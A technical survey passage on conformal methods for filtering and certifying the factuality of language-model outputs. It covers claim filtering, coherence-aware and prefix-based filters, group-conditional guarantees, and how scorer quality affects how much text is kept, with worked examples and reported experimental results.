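The guarantee also does not limit what the filter may remove. The filter can delete the most important claim, or the one that puts the others in context, and an empty response counts as correct. The true claims that remain can mislead. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 was asked about John Estes, listed four people of that name, and added that it could not tell which one the user meant. The shortened response described only Sleepy John Estes, a blues musician. A user asking about the American football player would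 have received true statements about the wrong man. Rubin-Toles and colleagues note that the definition does not require relevance either, so true statements that do not address the question would pass.

### What has to be exchangeable

In their theorem, Mohri and Hashimoto assume only that the pairs of prompts and references are exchangeable. But the proof also needs the model's responses and the scores to be exchangeable, because the numbers being sorted depend on both. The responses may be random, and the scores in their experiment came from five further random responses.

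When prompts and references are exchangeable, the scores usually are too. This holds if the system produces and scores every response in the same way, with fresh randomness each time. The scores can fail to be exchangeable even when the prompts are representative. Suppose the user looks through the calibration responses and regenerates a few that seem odd, but nobody does this after deployment. The calibration responses will then contain fewer confident mistakes than the new ones, so the threshold may be too low.

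Cherian and colleagues close the gap by treating each prompt, its response, the response's claims and their labels as one unit and assuming that these units are exchangeable. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses the same four-part unit for medical questions. As in conformal language modeling, dependence within a response does not invalidate the guarantee.

### Merging, and allowing some false claims

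Annotators label separate claims, but the user reads merged text. Mohri and Hashimoto therefore assume that merging neither adds nor removes a claim, so the reference entails the merged text exactly when it entails every claim in it. This assumption also saves labour, because an annotator can check each claim once instead of checking every shortened version of the response. A response with ten claims can have eleven such versions.

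GPT-4 did not always satisfy the assumption. In one example, it had to evaluate i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵ and got the middle term wrong. The filter deleted that step. When GPT-4 merged the remaining steps, it added a new one that substituted the two remaining results into the sum, although the prompt forbade additional reasoning. The new step was correct, but it was not in the original solution, so the calibrated filter had not checked it. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing users the list of claims next to the text so that they can check the merging.

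A variant of the theorem tolerates some false claims. The user chooses a fraction a, and calibration ensures that

P(at least a fraction a of the kept claims is true) ≥ 1−α.

If a response is acceptable when at least a fraction a of its remaining claims are true, a stricter threshold can make an acceptable response unacceptable. Suppose a = 0.7 and four claims score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, with only the one at 0.8 false. Keeping all four gives 75% true claims, which is enough, but deleting the one at 0.6 leaves only two true claims out of three. Each calibration response therefore contributes the lowest value above which every threshold is acceptable, which is 0.8 in this case. The lower bound on the probability of an acceptable response still holds, but the upper bound does not, because a lower threshold may be acceptable too. Mohri and Hashimoto tested requirements of 70% to 90% true claims,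 depending on the dataset, and found that these kept only a few more claims than requiring every claim to be true.

### The GPT-4 experiment

Mohri and Hashimoto ran their experiment with GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24. They took the first 50 inputs from each of three datasets: FActScore (biography requests), Natural Questions (real Google queries) and MATH (competition problems). They labelled the claims themselves and scored each claim by how often it recurred in the five extra responses. For the results below, they calibrated on all responses but one and tested on that one, repeating this for each response.

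| Dataset | Responses with no false claim, before | After filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 25–30% | about 80% | about half |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | about a quarter |
| MATH | 75% | about 90% | about a tenth |

On MATH, the method could also reach a 95% target while keeping most of the claims. The biographies improved most but also lost the most text. At the 80% target, most biographies lost about half their claims, so the method was trimming across the set rather than emptying the hard cases and leaving the easy ones alone.

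To test the theorem, Mohri and Hashimoto randomly split each dataset in half 1,000 times, calibrating on 25 responses and measuring correctness on the other 25. Average correctness closely matched the targets. This is a good check on the implementation, but it provides little evidence about future prompts. Shuffling a fixed dataset makes its two halves exchangeable by construction, so the averages would have matched the targets whichever 50 prompts they had used.

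Correctness varied across individual splits with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Mohri and Hashimoto attribute this to the choice of calibration set and expect it to shrink to zero as that set grows. But part of the spread comes from the test half, which has only 25 responses. For an 85% target, the Beta law gives the true correctness rate a standard deviation of 0.061 with 25 calibration responses. Measuring that rate on the test half adds an error of about 0.063. The combined standard deviation is √(0.061² + 0.063²), or about 0.088, close to the reported figure. The true correctness rate of a deployed threshold would therefore vary by only the first component, about 0.06. Even with an unlimited calibration set, the measured spread would still be about 0.07 unless the test set grew too.

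### When one step rests on another

Deleting a claim can make the claims around it unclear or leave them unsupported. In one shortened biography, a para-athlete took up high jumping "despite his condition", but the filter had deleted the sentence describing the condition. This is a minor flaw in a biography, but deleting a claim from a mathematical argument can remove the support for a step that depends on it.

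Rubin-Toles and colleagues give an example in which a model has to find two unknown coordinates, p and q, of points on a straight line. The model calculates the slope from one pair of points, writes a second expression for the slope that contains p, and sets the two equal. Later it makes an arithmetic mistake in solving for q. Conformal factuality deletes the mistake, but also the second expression for the slope. The line "setting these equal" remains, with one of the two expressions it refers to missing. The response counts as correct because every remaining step is true.

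Their stricter standard, coherent factuality, requires each kept step to be deducible from the prompt, accepted background knowledge and the kept steps before it. To apply it, they have GPT-4o draw a graph with an arrow from each step to the steps that rely on it. For any threshold, the filter first deletes the low-confidence steps, and then every step that relies, directly or indirectly, on a deleted one. Calibration finds the point at which each labelled solution stops being coherent and applies the usual rank rule. The guarantee becomes

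P(the kept steps are true and each follows from what precedes it) ≥ 1−α.

If annotators judge the shortened solutions directly, this lower bound holds even when the graphs are wrong, because a bad graph produces more incoherent solutions during calibration and so makes the threshold stricter. The upper bound requires good graphs. So does a less laborious kind of labelling that Rubin-Toles and colleagues also used, in which annotators judge single steps and rely on the graph for the connections between them. On MATH, the researchers calibrated with these step labels and tested with direct judgements, and both bounds held. On FELM, a set of word problems with only step labels, the results were somewhat off target.

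The test of coherent factuality reused GPT-4's MATH solutions from Mohri and Hashimoto's experiment. At 90% coherent factuality, the new method kept close to 80% of the steps, and at 85% it kept nearly 90%. Conformal factuality missed the targets when judged by coherent factuality. Running its filter and then removing unsupported steps produced coherent solutions, but this overshot the targets and so deleted more than necessary.

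GPT also made fewer errors when it completed coherent fragments. Its error rate was 28% when it solved the problems from scratch. When it started from fragments filtered at α = 0.05, its error rate was 10% with coherent fragments and 26% with fragments from conformal factuality. The difference was smaller at looser targets, for example 14% compared with 19% at α = 0.15. But coherence did not make the solutions more complete. At α = 0.1, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer with either method.

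The approach depends on the material having a logical order. The graphs that Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried to draw for biographies were nonsensical and sometimes circular. GPT-4o also struggled with long solutions. The first ten GPT-4o graphs that the team checked all met the team's definition, but only four of ten graphs from the open model Llama-3.1-70B did.

### Keeping only the beginning of a solution

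A simpler way to protect the connections is to keep everything up to some point and delete the rest. Since a step normally relies only on earlier ones, nothing that survives can depend on something the filter removed. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, do this with a method called CROP. It scores the steps of a finished solution for risk and returns all those before the first one whose risk is above the threshold. The guarantee is

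P(the returned steps include a labelled error) ≤ α.

With 99 calibration solutions and α = 0.05, CROP picks the highest threshold at which at most four of the returned beginnings contain an error, since (4+1)/(99+1) = 0.05. The guarantee is marginal and requires whole labelled solutions to be exchangeable. It does not cover whether the final answer is right or whether the written steps reflect how the model reached it.

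The table below compares three filters on an invented solution with five steps. Step 3 relies on step 2, and step 5 is false. The steps have confidences of 0.90, 0.50, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.40, and the filters delete any step with a confidence below 0.6.

| Filter | Steps kept | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal factuality | 1, 3, 4 | Each step stands or falls on its own score |
| Coherent factuality | 1, 4 | Step 3 relies on the deleted step 2 |
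| CROP | 1 | Step 2 is the first below the threshold |

CROP deletes the most here because one low score early in the output ends it. In practice, each method calibrates its own threshold, and CROP can use a more lenient one than conformal factuality because it is less likely to keep a false step.

Cheung and colleagues tested CROP on 2,819 solutions to arithmetic problems and GSM8K school mathematics problems. Only 402 contained a labelled error. At α = 0.05, CROP kept 97.2% of the steps on arithmetic and 81.6% on GSM8K. A calibrated rule that either accepts or rejects a whole solution kept 95.8% and 77.9%. The gain on GSM8K is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap.

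They then gave the beginnings to four smaller models to finish. In five of eight combinations of model and dataset, this led to more correct answers than the best of three alternatives: the question alone, the full original solution, or the output of the accept-or-reject rule. The largest gain was 5.5 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse on both datasets. Among solutions that had originally gone wrong, accuracy was at least 20 points higher than with the full solution if CROP stopped at or before the first error. If CROP went past the error, which the guarantee permits in rare cases, accuracy was 20 points lower than with the question alone.

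### Stopping while the model is still writing

The methods described so far start from a complete response. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, apply the threshold during generation. After each new step, their system scores the whole argument so far by adding a length penalty to a trained estimate of the argument's risk. When the score exceeds the threshold, the system stops and returns the argument without the last step.

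The guarantee can cover either of two events. "No-false" means that the returned argument contains no false step. "No-miss" means that it contains every true step the full argument would have had, though it may also contain false ones. No-miss addresses omissions, which other filters ignore, but only omissions of steps that the model would have written anyway.

No-false calibration uses each argument's score when its first false step appears and leaves out arguments without a false step. If 99 calibration arguments contain a false step and α = 0.1, the threshold is the tenth smallest of their scores. A new argument that contains a false step then has at most a 10% chance of getting past its first false step. If 40% of all arguments contain a false step, the overall error rate is at most 4%, so the rule is stricter than a 90% target for all responses requires.

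Wang and colleagues also require that the score never falls as the argument grows, which a large enough length penalty ensures. No-miss needs this condition because an early spike in the score would otherwise cut off later true steps. No-false holds without it because the system can include the first false step only if the score at that step is below the threshold. The smallest sufficient penalty depends on all possible inputs, so nobody can calculate it. Wang and colleagues estimated it from the calibration data, although the scorer in the proof is fixed before calibration.

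| Dataset, α = 0.1 | No-false: success rate | No-false: steps kept | No-miss: success rate | No-miss: steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 90.8% | 35% | 89.4% | 7% |
| GSM8K | 92.1% | 27% | 90.2% | 4% |
| General-knowledge questions | 89.9% | 25% | 90.0% | 10% |

Both events occurred about as often as intended, but No-false discarded at least 65% of the steps. No-miss removed very few, and between 9% and 25% of the steps it returned were false. On MATH, Rubin-Toles and colleagues kept far more steps than No-false did at the same nominal level. The data and scores differ, but calibrating only on flawed arguments may explain part of the gap.

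In another test, the system rewrote a risky step and carried on instead of stopping. On GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected 43% of wrong answers and spoiled 16% of right ones, judged against a reference answer from randomised rethinking. Filtering afterwards corrected 12% and spoiled 70%. The theorem covers only stopping and returning the argument, so the rewritten text has no guarantee.

### Choosing among whole responses instead

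Even a perfectly calibrated filter can only remove claims. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) argues that this often leaves responses incomplete or incoherent, and that having a language model rewrite what remains brings back the risk of invented claims. Its method calibrates which responses the system may return, without editing their text.

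The scorer rates each claim assuming the earlier ones are true, then multiplies the ratings to score the response. Three claims rated 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 give a score of 0.68. The system samples several responses, discards those that score below the threshold, and picks one of the rest at random. An explicit refusal is always one of the options, with a small weight. With ten responses and a weight of 5% for the refusal, the system refuses about 15% of the time if three responses pass, and always if none do.

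If the loss is 1 for a response with any false claim and 0 otherwise, the guarantee limits the same kind of error as conformal factuality, but for unedited text. The probability averages over the calibration prompts, the responses to them, the new prompt and the final random pick. In practice, the guarantee applies to picking from a fixed number of sampled responses, which matches picking from the model's full distribution only in the limit of many samples. On biographies and mathematics problems, Emmenegger and colleagues found the results more useful than filtered responses at the same error target, especially where claims depend on each other. The method needs at least one good response among the samples, while a filter can keep the true parts of a bad one.

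## Guarantees for groups of prompts instead of the average prompt (2024 to 2026)

Like the sampling methods, a filter that applies one threshold to every prompt can meet its target on average and still fail more often for some users. Suppose 80% of prompts concern well-known subjects and 20% concern obscure ones. If 95% of the shortened responses about well-known subjects are free of false claims, but only 70% of those about obscure subjects are, the average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. The filter meets a 90% target, but someone who asks only about obscure subjects gets responses containing false claims 30% of the time, three times the 10% that the target allows.

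Such a user would want a guarantee for each prompt separately:

P(at least one kept claim is false | the prompt is x) ≤ α, for every x.

No method can provide a useful guarantee for each individual prompt without assumptions about the data. Researchers have therefore looked for guarantees that are more specific than an average over all prompts, most often for groups of prompts that the user names in advance.

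### Why no filter can guarantee every single prompt

A prompt that makes up one in a million queries is missing from 99.9% of calibration sets of 1,000 prompts, so the labels in those sets contain no direct information about it. If every claim in the responses to this prompt were false and nothing else changed, the filter would still receive the same responses and scores, and nearly always the same calibration data, so it would keep claims about as often as it does now.

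In the second world, keeping any claim is an error. A filter that limits errors to 10% for every prompt in every possible world can therefore keep claims at most 10% of the time in that world, and at most about 10.1% of the time in the real world. So it must return an empty response to this prompt nearly 90% of the time, even if all the model's claims are correct.

In 2012, Vovk built on a lemma by Lei and Wasserman to prove the general result for inputs that each have probability zero, such as points on a continuous scale. A classifier's sets must then include each possible label with probability at least 1−α. With 1,000 classes and a 90% target, the sets would contain at least 900 labels on average. For numerical answers, the interval must be infinitely long at least 90% of the time.

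Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that a trivial, uninformative procedure does achieve exact coverage for every input. It returns all possible answers with probability 1−α and none otherwise. A filter could do the equivalent, and be just as uninformative, by returning the whole response with probability α and an empty response the rest of the time.

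The result has two exceptions. If a prompt appears many times in the calibration set, the user can calibrate on those cases alone. The user can also assume something about the distribution, for example that error rates change smoothly between similar inputs. This is a strong assumption for language models, since changing only a name or date can turn an easy question into a hard one.

Barber and colleagues also examined a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, however the group is defined. A crude way to get it is to keep the overall error rate at or below 0.5%. Even if all the errors then fall in one group with a tenth of the population, that group's error rate is at most 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that no method with this guarantee can produce essentially shorter prediction intervals on average, because "every group" includes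 groups made up of the very cases on which the method fails. For 99.5% overall coverage, split conformal prediction needs at least 199 calibration cases to have a finite threshold.

Predictions can be more useful when the user restricts the groups that the guarantee covers. Barber and colleagues measure the complexity of a collection of groups by its VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. If the VC dimension is more than about twice the number of data points, predictions may be no more useful than under a guarantee for all groups. If it is small compared with the number of data points in the smallest group, useful predictions are possible. A short list of topics easily meets this condition.

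### A separate threshold for each group

If the groups do not overlap, the user can calibrate each one on its own cases. Vovk showed that the rank argument then works within each group, so that

P(error | the prompt belongs to group G) ≤ α for every group G.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 calibration responses are about well-known subjects and 200 are about obscure ones, and the error target is 10%. A single threshold, set at rank 901, leaves 99 responses with a false claim. Suppose also, as in the table, that 59 of those are about obscure subjects.

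| Subjects | Calibration responses | Still containing a false claim, single threshold | Still containing a false claim, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 800 | 40 (5%) | 79 (9.9%) |
| Obscure | 200 | 59 (29.5%) | 19 (9.5%) |

Separate thresholds hardly change the total number of errors. They make the filter delete less on well-known subjects, where it had been deleting more than the target required, and more on obscure ones. Users who ask about obscure subjects get more reliable but shorter responses.

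Calibrating each group separately requires enough labelled cases in every group. At α = 0.1, a group with eight or fewer calibration responses has no finite threshold, so the filter deletes everything. Separate calibration also can't handle a prompt that belongs to several groups, such as a long medical question about a rare disease.

### A threshold that depends on the prompt

*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents a method that allows overlapping groups. It replaces the single threshold with a function of the prompt's features. The same three researchers adapted the method to language models in 2024.

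1. Rewrite the guarantee as weighted averages. Let X stand for the prompt's features, and let C be 1 if the filtered response is acceptable and 0 otherwise. Exact coverage for every value of X is equivalent to E[f(X) × (C − (1−α))] = 0 for every weighting function f, where E is the average over all cases.
2. Choose a limited class of weighting functions. With only the constant function f = 1, the equation gives ordinary marginal coverage. With a function that is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, the equation gives coverage within that group. The class contains all weighted sums of the chosen functions.
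3. Fit a threshold function from the same class. Each calibration response contributes the score of its highest-scoring false claim, as in conformal factuality. Quantile regression fits a function that about 90% of these scores should fall below, if α = 0.1. It charges 0.9 per unit for a score above the function and 0.1 per unit for a score below it, then minimises the total.
4. Add the new case to the regression. Its score is unknown, because nobody has labelled its claims, so the method considers every possible value S. The threshold is the largest S that is no higher than the fitted function's value for the new prompt. Gibbs and colleagues found an efficient way to compute this without trying the values one by one.

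The fit balances the penalties for scores above and below the function within every group in the list. In a group of 200 cases, the penalties balance when 20 scores lie above the function and 180 below it, because 20 × 0.9 = 180 × 0.1. Otherwise, moving the function up or down for that group would lower the total penalty. The same argument applies to any other weighting function in the class.

The regression treats the new case exactly like the calibration cases, so under exchangeability the new case is as likely as any of them to lie above the function. Step 4 is necessary because without it the function would fit the calibration cases better than the new one. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, ordinary quantile regression fell noticeably short of its target when the number of functions was 5% to 10% of the number of calibration cases.

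For independent cases with continuous scores and K groups, the guarantee is

1−α ≤ P(acceptable | X in G) ≤ 1−α + K / ((n+1) × P(X in G)).

The lower bound holds without the continuity condition. With five groups and 1,000 calibration prompts, coverage can exceed the target by up to 2.5 percentage points in a group that contains 20% of prompts. In a group with 2% of prompts, the limit is 25 points above the target, so the upper bound no longer restricts coverage and the filter may delete far more than necessary. A randomised version gives exact coverage in every group, but it can filter the same response differently on different runs.

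The guarantee extends only to the functions the analyst chooses and their weighted sums. Suppose the groups are medical questions, nonmedical questions, questions about common subjects and questions about rare subjects, and each combination of question type and subject makes up a quarter of all prompts. Coverage could be 80% for medical questions about rare subjects and nonmedical questions about common ones, and 100% for the other two combinations. Each of the four named groups would still have 90% coverage. To guarantee coverage for medical questions about rare subjects, the analyst has to list them as a separate group.

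If there are more functions than calibration cases, the regression can pass through every point, whatever the new score is, and the threshold becomes infinite. Gibbs and colleagues also handle richer classes of functions by penalizing complicated ones. Coverage is then no longer exact, but they can estimate the error for a given weighting. The guarantees on weighted averages also apply to certain changes in the mix of prompts.

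### One calibration set can still miss the target for a group

These guarantees are conditional on the group but still average over calibration sets. When each group has its own threshold, the Beta law describes how much true coverage varies across those sets. In the example with a 10% error target, the standard deviation is about 1.1 percentage points for the 800 well-known cases and about 2.1 points for the 200 obscure cases.

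With more groups, at least one is more likely to have coverage well below the target. A group with 200 calibration cases has about an 8% chance of getting a threshold with true coverage below 87%. Among ten such groups, the chance that at least one falls below 87% is about 57%. An operator who wants 95% confidence that all ten meet the 90% target can use the binomial test from *Learn then Test* with a Bonferroni correction. Each group's threshold can then leave a false claim in at most 9 of its 200 calibration responses, compared with 19 under the average guarantee.

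For overlapping groups, Duchi, in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, proved a two-layer guarantee in 2025. It applies to ordinary quantile regression, without the new case in the fit. With high probability over calibration sets, the error rate in every group is at most α plus a margin of order

√(α × K log n / m) + K log n / m,

where m is the expected number of calibration cases in the group. The margin therefore grows with the number of groups and shrinks as a group gets more data. Duchi shows that, up to logarithmic factors, no threshold rule of this kind can improve on this rate in general.

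The theorem does not specify the constant in front of the margin, so an operator cannot calculate the margin for a particular system. If the constant were 1, the margin for ten groups of 100 cases each would be about 95 percentage points. The result shows how coverage depends on the amount of data, but the binomial calculation is far more useful for a handful of separate groups.

Duchi notes that the method of Gibbs and colleagues seems to give better coverage in practice, although it lacks this kind of proof. Gibbs and colleagues found in simulations that its coverage stayed close to the target across calibration sets.

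### The biography test

Cherian and colleagues tested the method on short biographies. They sampled 8,516 names from Wikipedia, had GPT-3.5-Turbo write a biography of each person, and had GPT-4o split the text into claims. A language model then labelled the claims using Wikipedia passages. Cherian and colleagues accepted a filtered biography if it contained at most three false claims, because their scores here did not separate true claims from false ones well enough for a stricter standard. When they allowed no false claims, their adaptive method could seldom offer more than a 50% probability of success.

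The test compared a single threshold with one that depended on how many views the person's Wikipedia page received in January 2023. In each of 200 trials, the team calibrated on 5,890 biographies and tested on 2,500. They divided the test cases into five groups by page views, from more than a million to fewer than 100.

With a single threshold, the error rate varied from group to group, and filtered biographies of less popular people were substantially less likely to be acceptable. The conditional method held the error rate close to the target in every group. As in the example with separate thresholds, it kept more claims than the single threshold in biographies of popular people and fewer in those of obscure people.

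The theorem does not guarantee coverage in these five groups, because Cherian and colleagues used a cubic polynomial in the number of page views in the regression instead of an indicator for each group. They proved coverage for averages weighted by such polynomials, but only observed that coverage was also accurate within the groups. The evidence is weakest for people with fewer than 100 views, who made up 1.5% of the data, or about 88 calibration cases and 38 test cases per trial. Running many trials on the same 8,516 biographies reduces the noise from splitting the data but does not add more people to this group.

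To use this filter, an operator has to look up each person's page views before choosing the threshold. The test results also don't cover people without a Wikipedia page, who are probably even harder for the model.

### Changing the stated probability instead of the text

A strict target can leave so little text that the response is useless. In one of Cherian and colleagues' examples, a user asks how often people need a shingles vaccine. Conformal factuality deleted nearly the whole response to reach a 90% probability that no false claim remained. With the target probability lowered to 63%, their filter could keep almost all of it.

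Their level-adaptive method therefore sets a separate error level α(X) for each prompt and reports 1−α(X) to the user. The analyst uses one set of labelled data to find the strictest level at which each response keeps enough of its claims, then trains a regression on that set to predict this level from features of the prompt and response. The conditional method then calibrates the threshold on a second labelled set, using each case's own level instead of the common α.

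The guarantee now concerns whether the stated probabilities are accurate. Similarly, if a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. To get this property, the analyst adds functions that indicate which range the stated probability falls in. The theorem then implies that, among responses with a stated probability between 70% and 80%, between 70% and 80% are acceptable on average. The analyst can also require this within each named group of prompts.

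If the class contains only the constant function, the guarantee is nearly worthless, because the stated probabilities have to be right only on average over all prompts. When Cherian and colleagues tested this case on artificial data, the stated and actual probabilities were unrelated. Adding a single function of the stated level made them agree.

The main test used several thousand medical questions from four collections, answered by GPT-3.5-Turbo. A claim counted as true if another call to the same model judged that the reference answer supported it. The goal was to keep at least 70% of the claims in each response without leaving any false ones. Cherian and colleagues repeated the test on 100 random splits, each with 2,354 calibration questions and 500 test questions.

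| Filter | Stated probability of no false claim | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed level, original score | 90% | 24% on average |
| Fixed level, improved score | 90% | 39% on average |
| Level-adaptive, improved score | about 50% to 85% | at least 70% in most responses |

The stated probabilities closely matched the share of acceptable responses in each range. The theorem covers that match on average over calibration sets, but not the 70% retention. Retention depends on how well the regression predicts the right level, and the stated probability was also restricted to between 50% and 90%. A response that would need a level below 50% to keep 70% of its claims therefore loses more claims than intended.

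The method returns longer responses that are more likely to contain an error, together with a fair estimate of that risk. It does not make the model more accurate. The estimate helps a reader who can check a response with a stated 55% probability of being error-free and rely more on one with 85%. It helps much less if software passes on the text without it. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* that varying error rates are unsuitable for high-stakes uses that require a fixed guarantee.

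### Keeping the error rate fixed by scoring claims together

Noh and colleagues use the same error rate for all prompts and try to keep more claims by scoring them better. Their method, MACI, combines several language models to estimate the probability that each claim is true. It sorts the claims from most to least probable and computes a running product of their probabilities. The filter keeps claims as long as the product stays at or above the threshold.

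Suppose four claims have estimated probabilities of being true of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. The running products are 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.50, so with a threshold of 0.8 the filter keeps the first three claims. If the estimates were right and the claims independent, the product would be the probability that all the kept claims are true. Because the probabilities are multiplied, each claim in a long response has to meet a stricter standard than in a short one, whereas conformal factuality compares every claim with the same threshold regardless of length. MACI also randomises whether to keep the claim at the boundary.

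MACI calibrates separately within non-overlapping groups, such as types of medical question. Noh and colleagues prove that this makes the probability of keeping only true claims at least 1−α in every group. As with conformal factuality, the guarantee does not require accurate scores or independent claims, and it holds on average over calibration sets.

MACI's advantage in retained text has weaker support. Noh and colleagues derive the best possible filter assuming that the probabilities are exactly right and the labels are independent. In their experiments with estimated probabilities, MACI met its targets and kept substantially more claims than earlier conformal filters. The theorem does not guarantee how much text is kept, so anyone deploying MACI in a new setting would have to measure it.

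### Prompt-dependent thresholds for sets of responses

The same idea works for methods that return several responses and guarantee that at least one is correct. In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) sample a fixed number of responses and rate each with a separate model, where lower scores are better. For each calibration prompt, they record the lowest score among the correct responses. They then use these scores in the method of Gibbs and colleagues to set a threshold that varies with the prompt, and the system returns every response that scores at or below it.

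Ye and colleagues prove coverage for every non-negative weighting function in the chosen class, averaged over calibration sets. They assume that the set contains a correct response exactly when the best score among the correct responses is within the threshold. This assumption can fail when all the sampled responses are wrong. In their artificial data, such a prompt gets the maximum score of 1, so a threshold of 1 would count as a success even though the set contains no correct answer. The floor on the error rate that limits other sampling methods therefore also applies here.

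In their test on TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B, they divided the questions into two groups based on how much the sampled answers varied and how poorly the rating model scored them. The harder group contained about 7.5% of the questions. The table shows the results for a target of 80%.

| Rule | Overall coverage | Coverage in the worse group | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 80.0% | 65.1% | 1.43 |
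| Prompt-dependent threshold, without the conformal correction | 79.6% | 76.3% | 1.69 |
| Prompt-dependent threshold, with the correction | 79.6% | 76.3% | 1.69 |
| The same, with shortened sets | 76.2% | 65.4% | 1.21 |

The prompt-dependent threshold raised coverage in the worse group by 11 points but also made the sets larger. The conformal correction made no visible difference here, which is unsurprising with only two groups. In a test on artificial data with ten levels of difficulty and a 90% target, the correction raised the lowest coverage from 84.3% to 88.7%.

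Ye and colleagues present the version with shortened sets as their main method. It cuts off the returned list after the best-rated response, which can remove a correct answer further down. The theorem does not cover this step, and on TriviaQA it removed nearly all of the gain in the worse group. The definition of the harder group also came from the calibration data, although the theorem assumes the features are fixed in advance.

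On GSM8K, with a 95% target, a single threshold covered 79.9% of questions in the worst of five groups and returned 4.7 responses on average. The shortened version covered 88.5% with 2.4 responses. Returning only the best-rated response covered 86.5% of the worst group and 96.4% of all questions, so a calibrated set adds little when the rating model is this good.

Ye and colleagues also offer a certificate in the two-layer form, which they try to achieve by aiming for a slightly lower error rate. They call it "PAC conditional coverage", but it covers only the average prompt, not each prompt or group.

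The certificate also depends on other assumptions, including that the scores for each prompt have a smooth distribution, and its safety margin contains a constant that users do not know. The proof is also incomplete, because it applies the average-coverage theorem for ordinary quantile regression to a version with an added penalty. Gibbs and colleagues show that a penalty can shift coverage away from the target, and the certificate's margin does not account for this. In their tests on artificial data, Ye and colleagues set δ to 0.90, which would give only 10% confidence even if the proof were complete.

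### When naming groups in advance is enough

Group guarantees are most useful when an operator already knows which differences matter, can recognise them in a new prompt, and can label enough cases of each kind. For example, a medical service could list its main types of question, and a company could list the languages its customers use.

Covering a rare group by random sampling takes many labelled prompts. If a group makes up 1.5% of prompts, collecting 200 cases of it takes about 13,300. An operator who sets a separate threshold for each group can avoid most of this labelling by deliberately collecting extra prompts from the rare group. The rank argument only needs the cases within a group to be exchangeable with new ones from the same group, so the groups' shares in the calibration set do not have to match their shares in use. The extra cases must still be typical of the group. Prompts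 that an employee invents may be easier or harder than those that real users send.

The guarantee does not cover groups that nobody thought to specify. If users later complain about poor responses on, say, local history, the operator can add that group and recalibrate, but should use new labelled cases. Choosing a group because the current calibration set happened to show many errors in it would break the assumption that the groups were fixed beforehand.

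Coverage can also vary widely within a named group. A 90% guarantee for obscure subjects permits 98% coverage on half of them and 82% on the other half. Splitting the group would reveal the difference but leave fewer labelled cases in each half, and no amount of splitting would guarantee coverage for one person's question.

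## How the scorer changes the output and why empty answers count as correct (2024 to 2026)

The scorer ranks the claims, and the threshold only sets where to cut that ranking, whether it applies to all prompts or varies by group. If false claims often score higher than true ones, the filter has to delete many true claims to remove the false ones. The guarantee on errors holds either way, so a user cannot tell from it how good the scorer is.

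### Why any fixed scorer gives a valid guarantee

The rank argument behind conformal factuality requires only that the same procedure, fixed in advance, scores the claims in every response. It does not require true claims to score higher than false ones. Mohri and Hashimoto therefore state their theorem for any function that scores claims, which includes one that assigns scores at random.

The table shows the scores that two scorers give the same claims, labelled T for true and F for false. With four calibration responses and α = 0.2, the rank is 5 × 0.8 = 4, so the threshold is the highest score of any false calibration claim.

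| Response | Claims | Good scorer | Bad scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration 1 | T, T, F | 0.90, 0.80, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.50 |
| Calibration 2 | T, F, T | 0.70, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.40 |
| Calibration 3 | F, T, T | 0.10, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.50 |
| Calibration 4 | T, T, F | 0.95, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.90, 0.70 |
| Threshold | | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| New response | T, T, T, F | 0.90, 0.70, 0.60, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.95, 0.30, 0.60 |
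| Kept | | Three true claims | One true claim |

With either scorer, the filter has a 4/5 chance of removing every false claim from a new response. But the good scorer's threshold would keep all eight true claims in the calibration set, while the bad scorer's would keep only two.

A random scorer does even worse when responses contain several false claims. Suppose each response has 20 claims, three of them false, and the scorer gives every claim a random number between 0 and 1. If the filter removes claims that score at or below a threshold t, it removes all three false claims with probability t³. For a 90% target and a large calibration set, t is about 0.965, so the filter keeps only about 3.5% of claims, whether true or false, and removes every claim from about half of the responses.

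### Which scorers keep more text

Mohri and Hashimoto compared four practical scorers on GPT-4's responses. The first scored claims at random, and the second gave higher scores to claims that appeared earlier in the response. The third used GPT-4's stated confidence in each claim, from 0 to 1. The fourth, which they used for their main results, counted how often each claim recurred in extra responses. These counts often tied, so they broke ties with GPT-4's stated confidence.

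Correctness stayed close to the target with every scorer, as the theorem predicts. The two scorers that used GPT-4 offered a reasonable trade-off between correctness and the amount of text deleted, and the frequency scorer did particularly well.

Mohri and Hashimoto also tried replacing each score with the claim's rank within its own response. The filter then deletes a similar share of every response, so the amount deleted varies less, but it deletes more on average. A claim's rank doesn't measure whether one response is more doubtful overall than another.

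The frequency scorer takes a lot of compute because it needs five extra responses to every prompt. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for scorers that need less compute in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where the system gives the model reference text along with the question. They assumed that this text always contains enough information for a correct answer, so a scorer can check claims against it.

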